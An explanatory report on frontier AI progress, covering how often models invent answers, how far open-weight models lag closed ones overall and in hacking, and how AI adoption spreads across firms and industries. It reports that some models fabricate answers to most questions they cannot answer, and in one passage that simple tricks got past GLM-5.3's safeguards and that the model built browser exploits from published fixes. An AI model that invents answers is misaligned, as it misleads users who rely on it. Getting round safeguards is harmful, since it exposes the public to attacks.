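GPT-6.2 Astra invented an answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Yet Argon was only a few points behind Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index.

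Developers can reduce guessing by rewarding a model for answering "I don't know", so the difference may reflect their training choices more than their technical ability. The difference still matters to users, since a hospital might reasonably prefer Argon to a model that scores higher on the index.

### How long leads last

Open-weight models provide the best public record of how quickly others catch up, because their release dates and scores are known. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the public release of the first closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's parameters. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that compares models over time.

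As of 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag depends partly on when someone measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Measuring only on release days therefore makes open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they usually are. The method also misses models that companies have finished but not released, so the top laboratories' true lead is probably longer.

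Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models in the first five months of 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the capabilities index. At a steady 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The measured lag can be shorter because the best score rises in jumps, so an open-weight model may be far below the current record yet match a record set only a few months earlier.

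The size of a measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Kimi did much better on Artificial Analysis's own scores. Willison (2026) reported in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the model scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53.

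Most measurements show a wider gap in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested earlier models and found that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025 but had since narrowed.

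| Ability | Source | Open-weight models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Several | 4 months |
| Overall | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Overall | Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | About 7 months |

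The table does not show that hacking always lags. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model from December 2025 but about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged less in hacking than overall. The October hacking figures also predate the release of Kimi's parameters, so the gap may have narrowed a little since.

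All these lags are short compared with the difference in computing power. If the United States has received about seven times as much as China, and leading models' computing power grows fourfold a year, a Chinese company with a seventh of an American rival's computing power should be about seventeen months behind. The best Chinese open-weight models trail by less than half that. The gap may be smaller because American computing power is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers, and because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

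A lead of three to seven months is unlikely to be decisive if a takeoff lasts three years, as in Tom Davidson's central estimate, but it could be if the takeoff lasts only a few months.

### One broken link

Charles Jones thinks that essential tasks that improve slowly will delay the economic gains from AI, but he argues that they may also make its dangers arrive sooner. When a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, someone can do great harm by damaging one link. His examples are a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

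In the weak-link formula, losses can be much larger than gains. With an elasticity of 0.5, making a tenth of the economy's work ten times as productive raises output by only about 10%, as in the earlier example. If an attacker cut the same work to a tenth of its normal level, output would fall by 47%. Even unlimited productivity in that work would raise output by only about 11%, while stopping the work entirely would reduce output to zero. A country could therefore be exposed to large harms decades before it sees large benefits.

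The formula exaggerates damage that people can repair quickly. A bank that closes for two days, for example, does not ruin an economy. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an attacker could burn out electrical transformers, which can take years to replace, by making digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes.

Attackers need less than defenders because they have to find only one weakness, while defenders have to fix every one. If a country has 100 essential systems and each has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. Many of these systems cannot stop running for an update, or they depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Programs that update often, such as web browsers, are safer.

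But even browsers are briefly vulnerable when a security fix has been published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that were at this stage. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The best closed models had surpassed its hacking skills months earlier.

Anthropic's experience suggests how valuable a lead in hacking is. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic limited its release to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 gave anyone who downloaded it strong abilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple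 tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's Firefox test supports the main point.

Someone who wants to cause harm with AI needs it to pass a certain level, but someone who wants to dominate also needs rivals to still be below that level. Quick copying of AI capabilities therefore makes harm more likely and dominance less likely. A forecaster could reasonably expect serious AI-assisted attacks soon and still doubt that any country will rule the others through AI.

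A narrow lead might be enough for dominance, but only if it removed every rival's ability to strike back. A reliable way to find missile submarines would come closest, provided the rival's other missiles were also vulnerable. The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union during that time, but the United States did not attack.

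### Testing whether leads last and spread

If a lead in AI helps a laboratory extend that lead, followers should fall further behind as AI does more of the research. Raschka's figures do not show this so far. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leaders, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Ergo 175 days. The gap in hacking, as measured by AISI, narrowed over roughly the same period. But people still did most of the work at every laboratory in those years, so the figures are weak evidence about a period of automated research.

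Researchers should record the lag in capability as well as in months. If two companies followed the same accelerating path three months apart, the gap between their models would grow much larger, but a record kept only in months would show no change. The capabilities index measures this gap poorly because the amount of capability each point represents depends on its designers' choices. A practical measure would be better, such as the share of a fixed set of hacking or engineering tasks that the leader's model can do and the follower's cannot.

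To find out whether leads spread, researchers could give every new model the same tests in many fields and track each company's results over several generations. SemiAnalysis's eleven fields would be a good start. If leads do spread and OpenAI is ahead in mathematics this year, its later models should gain more than its rivals' in chip design and biology, after allowing for what each company spends on those fields. Outsiders can't easily observe this spending, so the companies would have to disclose it, at least to the researchers.

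An easier way to test whether a lead in one capability becomes a lead in all is to compare how far open-weight models lag in each field. If ability is general, the lags should settle at about the same length in every field that developers care about. If, on the same set of models, hacking stays six months behind while general ability stays three months behind, leads are at least partly specific to their fields. Anyone forecasting a military advantage would then need to measure military ability directly, because a lead in chatbots would not reliably predict it.

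## Does AI spread as one technology or use by use?

A laboratory's lead in AI changes the economy only once people use what the laboratory has built. A single adoption curve can describe how AI spreads only if industries such as insurance, construction and health care adopt it over roughly the same years.

### Four stages with four speed limits

The best-known argument for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI's largest effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean that people should expect AI to spread as other powerful technologies have, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

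They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan gave an example of each from software:

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A language model | Ideas, experiments and computing power |
| Application | A code editor with AI built in | Making the model reliable enough to sell |
| Adoption | People make simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn a tool and change their habits |
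| Reorganisation | Software personalised for each user | Changes to organisations, rules and laws that many people must agree on |

Each stage has different limits, so faster progress at one does little for the others. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a product two more, adoption six and reorganisation fifteen, for a total of twenty-five years. If AI made research on methods ten times as fast, the total would fall only to about twenty-three years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore spend little time on recursive self-improvement, which is central to most forecasts of a fast takeoff. They think most obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote to a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

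The last stage is the least predictable because institutions may not change at all, whereas people change their habits slowly but fairly steadily. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or another outside constraint holds up the rest. In law and research, competition can cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer briefs, the judge has more to read and the case ends no sooner.

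Narayanan and Kapoor's theory covers everything called AI, so in that respect it treats AI as a single technology. But it implies that AI will spread use by use, because each application has to go through the last three stages separately. General models make the second stage easier. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each step up reduces the work needed to get a computer to do a new task. They do not think more general models shorten the other two stages much.

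### An AI that a firm could hire

Others think that firms will eventually be able to adopt AI without most of the reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). A firm can usually take on a new employee without reorganising. It gives her an email account and some documents, and she asks colleagues about the rest. If an AI could join a firm in the same way, adoption would be more like hiring than electrification.

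Aschenbrenner argued that AI's economic value could jump suddenly, because weaker models take so much work to install that many firms will barely have finished doing so when the substitute worker arrives. The jump would reach many occupations at once, since the same product could be used for every job that people do on a computer. Tom Davidson built a milder version of this idea into his 2023 takeoff model, in which firms can make the changes they need within about a year.

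The analogy with hiring also has limits. A hospital cannot let an unlicensed doctor treat patients, however good she is, and a bank would not let a new employee approve large loans in her first week. An AI worker would face the same rules until someone changed them. It would also need to learn and remember a firm's unwritten habits, which current models do poorly. It would do only remote work, which excludes nursing, construction and most retail work.

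So far, companies do not seem able to sell AI as a substitute worker. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to help them use its models for advice on spraying pesticides. That looks more like installing machinery than supplying staff. But this evidence only concerns present systems, and someone who expects a substitute worker in 2030 would not expect firms to be hiring one now.

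The two sides may also be arguing about different things. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

### A billion users and a quarter of firms

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Few products have reached so many people so quickly, and people could start using it without reorganising anything.

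Firms have been slower to adopt AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that had was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a collection of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

AI use varies widely between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in May at 39.7% in information, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows farming, transport and construction lagging, and manufacturing in the lower half of industries. Use also varies within industries. Nursing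 and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

AI use rises with firm size mainly among larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. All the groups below 50 employees were between 21% and 24%. The smallest firms were slightly ahead of those with five to 19 employees, perhaps because a shop owner can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission.

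AI use may differ less between countries than between industries, at least for programming. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, which had only a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. Programmers in many countries can download the same tools, so AI coding can spread around the world faster than AI spreads from software firms to construction firms in the same town.

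Official figures on AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of large firms said yes. When it asked instead about "any of its business functions", about 30% did. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The share reporting use barely changed, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so respondents seem to have understood that the new name meant the same technology.

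### Counting users and counting hours

Other sources give very different numbers, and Benaich (2026) compares several of them in *AI adoption in 2026*. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and nearly nine in ten reported regular use. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the American firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only the firms in its own records.

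*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms with surveys of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees.

| What was counted | Source | Share using AI |
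|---|---|---|
| Organisations worldwide, mostly judged by staff at larger ones | McKinsey, in Benaich | Nearly 90% |
| Firms in four rich countries | Yotzov and colleagues | 69% |
| American firms that paid for AI, among those in Ramp's data | Ramp, in Benaich | 56% |
| American workers using generative AI, November 2025 | Allen | 41% |
| American firms weighted by employees, winter 2025–26 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 32% |
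| American firms, autumn 2026 | Kent Applied | 25% |
| American work hours | Narayanan | 0.5–3.5% |

Much of this spread comes from whether adoption is measured by firms or by workers. If 90 firms with 5 employees each do not use AI and 10 firms with 500 each do, only 10% of firms use AI, but they employ 92% of the workers. Some workers also use AI at firms that have not adopted it.

Narayanan said in a talk that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted at most 3.5% of working hours. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. If AI assists 3.5% of hours and saves 27% of the time in them, the average saving in Acemoglu's forecast, it saves about 1% of all working time, which most managers would not notice.

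The number of users can therefore rise fast while the economy barely changes, and a forecaster who extrapolates from user numbers will expect a transformation within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the problem as "deployment is not diffusion". They note that for almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. But in August 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. This weakens their example, because a product change removed what had looked like a slow human obstacle without users having to learn anything new.

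They also dismissed a widely shared chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users because growth had slowed and the total was only about 200 million a year later. The user total has since grown about sixfold, so that part of the argument now looks weak.

AI still has a narrow role inside firms. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of firms saw no change in total employment from AI last winter, compared with 94.6% two years earlier.

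The working paper contains a sign of what the later stages may look like. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for both factors, the researchers found no significant relationship between job cuts and how much individual workers used AI. These are only correlations, and firms that were already restructuring may have bought AI as part of that process. But they fit the idea that the number of people with a chatbot is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

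### Seventeen times the code and 1.3 times the releases

Software is the best place to study how a gain from AI spreads through a whole production process, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which finishes the line a programmer is typing; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete an assigned job alone.

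They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-users in the same week would have been unreliable, because many of them might have been using AI privately. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
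| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. People still have to review changes, fit them together and decide when a program is ready, and AI has sped up those steps much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. With that elasticity, the weak-link formula implies that if writing code made up half the cost of a release and became free, releases would rise by only 26%.

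That number is slightly lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti inferred for the whole economy, which supports economists who expect bottlenecks to limit AI's gains. But Demirer and colleagues measured it while most teams still reviewed code in the old way. A firm that reorganised around AI, or let agents do more of the reviewing, might avoid some of this limit.

Some of the gain also disappears after release. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose, but use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or customers may need time to find them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

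Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a team could put twice as many improvements into each version without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only through ratings and downloads, and they cannot see most of the software that companies write for their own use. The true gain could well be larger than 30%, but it seems very unlikely to be near 180%.

Some evidence suggests that the extra speed causes trouble later for software teams. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered more changes but had less stable systems. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the instability.

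Scientists report a similar backlog. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

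A longer backlog is not necessarily wasted effort. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month. If AI raises the number of ideas from twenty to forty, the laboratory still tests ten, but it can pick the best quarter instead of the best half, so it may discover more with the same equipment. The gain depends on how well the laboratory can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them. The survey recorded what scientists thought had happened and did not count discoveries.

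### From a level of AI to an economy

In the coding study, a large gain at the start of the process became a small one at the end. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked forecasters to make the same sort of conversion for the whole American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They paid participants for their time, which averaged about eight hours.

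Karger and colleagues described three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

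The researchers told everyone that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, custom or technical difficulties might delay its use. The answers therefore show how forecasters get from a level of capability to an economy. These are the economists' estimates, with average probabilities in the first row and median forecasts in the others:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
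| Chance of this scenario | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Work hours that generative AI assists, 2050 | 25% | 45% | 62% |

The median economist expected AI to assist only a quarter of working hours in 2030, even if it beats people at most things by then. The growth row is limited evidence because it covers the years when AI would still be reaching that level. The forecast for the late 2040s is a fairer test, because firms would have had well over a decade to adapt. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 5.3% for AI specialists. Growth of 3.5% would be fast for the United States, but the country has grown faster before, notably after the Second World War.

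The reason economists gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion, and many mentioned electricity, cars or personal computers. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 59% in the slow one, a difference of about ten million workers.

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from uncertainty about AI. They split the total variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into the part within each scenario and the part between scenarios. With the slow and moderate scenarios combined, the second part is roughly

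p × (1 − p) × (difference in average growth)²

where p is the chance of rapid progress. With p at 0.14 and a difference of about one percentage point, this gives 0.12. The total variance was about 2.2, so knowing which scenario will come true would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty, in line with their exact figure of 5.1%. Disagreements between economists show the same pattern. Differences over what a given level of AI would do to growth by 2030 made up 16% of the total variance, and differences over how fast AI will progress made up 0.3%.

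In this survey, people who disagreed about AI and growth mostly disagreed about the economy. This contradicts a common explanation, which the economist Tom Cunningham gave in 2025, that they mostly disagree about the technology. A second panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

The small share depends on economists' beliefs, and it could be wrong if they are. If they expected rapid AI to bring growth of 15% a year, as some models of takeoff would allow, the same formula would give about 19, many times the variance that Karger and colleagues found, and the pace of AI would be almost the only thing that mattered. The survey may also have encouraged caution, because the forecasting page displayed decades of past growth. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

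Each scenario also bundles abilities together, a problem that bears more directly on diffusion. The rapid scenario includes both brilliant software and capable robots, and respondents could not choose one without the other. Judging from the written explanations, people who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Some of what Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about which abilities will arrive, though they think the effect is small. A future survey could settle this by splitting the rapid scenario in two, one with capable robots and one without.

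### Telling one wave from many

Existing data are a poor test of whether AI spreads as one technology or use by use, because most of them record only whether a firm uses AI at all, not how use in one place relates to use in another.

A simple test would be to check whether lagging industries follow the leaders' path. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. On the standard version, the odds of adoption (the share of firms using the technology divided by the share not using it) grow by the same percentage every year. In the Census figures, the national odds rose from 0.21 to 0.33 between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, a rate of about 66% a year. The odds in May were 0.66 in information and 0.16 in retail. If both industries are on the same curve and move at the national pace, retail's lag is

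ln(0.66 / 0.16) / ln(1.66) ≈ 2.8 years

so about 40% of retailers should be using AI in early 2029, by which time information should have passed 70%. If retail stalls at 20% because its office work is small and shelf-stacking robots are not ready, that would be evidence for many waves.

If AI spreads as one technology, the release of a much better general model should speed up adoption in most industries at about the same time. If it spreads use by use, adoption should jump after particular products or rule changes, such as a cheap warehouse robot or a new law on automated diagnosis, and neighbouring industries should hardly respond.

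Firms' plans could serve as a baseline for judging whether AI adoption is surprising. TechInformed reports on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared how many firms expected to use AI with how many did six months later. In 2023, firms overestimated the growth in AI use. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

The Census Bureau could learn still more by asking the same firms each year about their use of AI in the 15 business functions. If AI spreads as one technology, a firm that starts with marketing should soon also use it in finance, purchasing and customer service. If most firms still use it in only three functions by 2029, each function probably has its own obstacles. The Bureau should also ask what share of the hours in each function AI assists, and what share of the work it finishes without a person.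 A firm where one manager tries a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its claims department both now answer yes.

Researchers could build on the coding study to tell a delay from a permanent limit. They could follow, for several years, developers who adopted the same tool in the same month. If these developers' releases kept rising long after their coding had levelled off, and rose faster than those of similar developers with no tool, that would suggest teams were reorganising around faster coding, as factory owners eventually reorganised around electric motors. If releases stayed at 1.3 times the old level until a new tool took over the reviewing, that would suggest reviewing needed its own AI capability.
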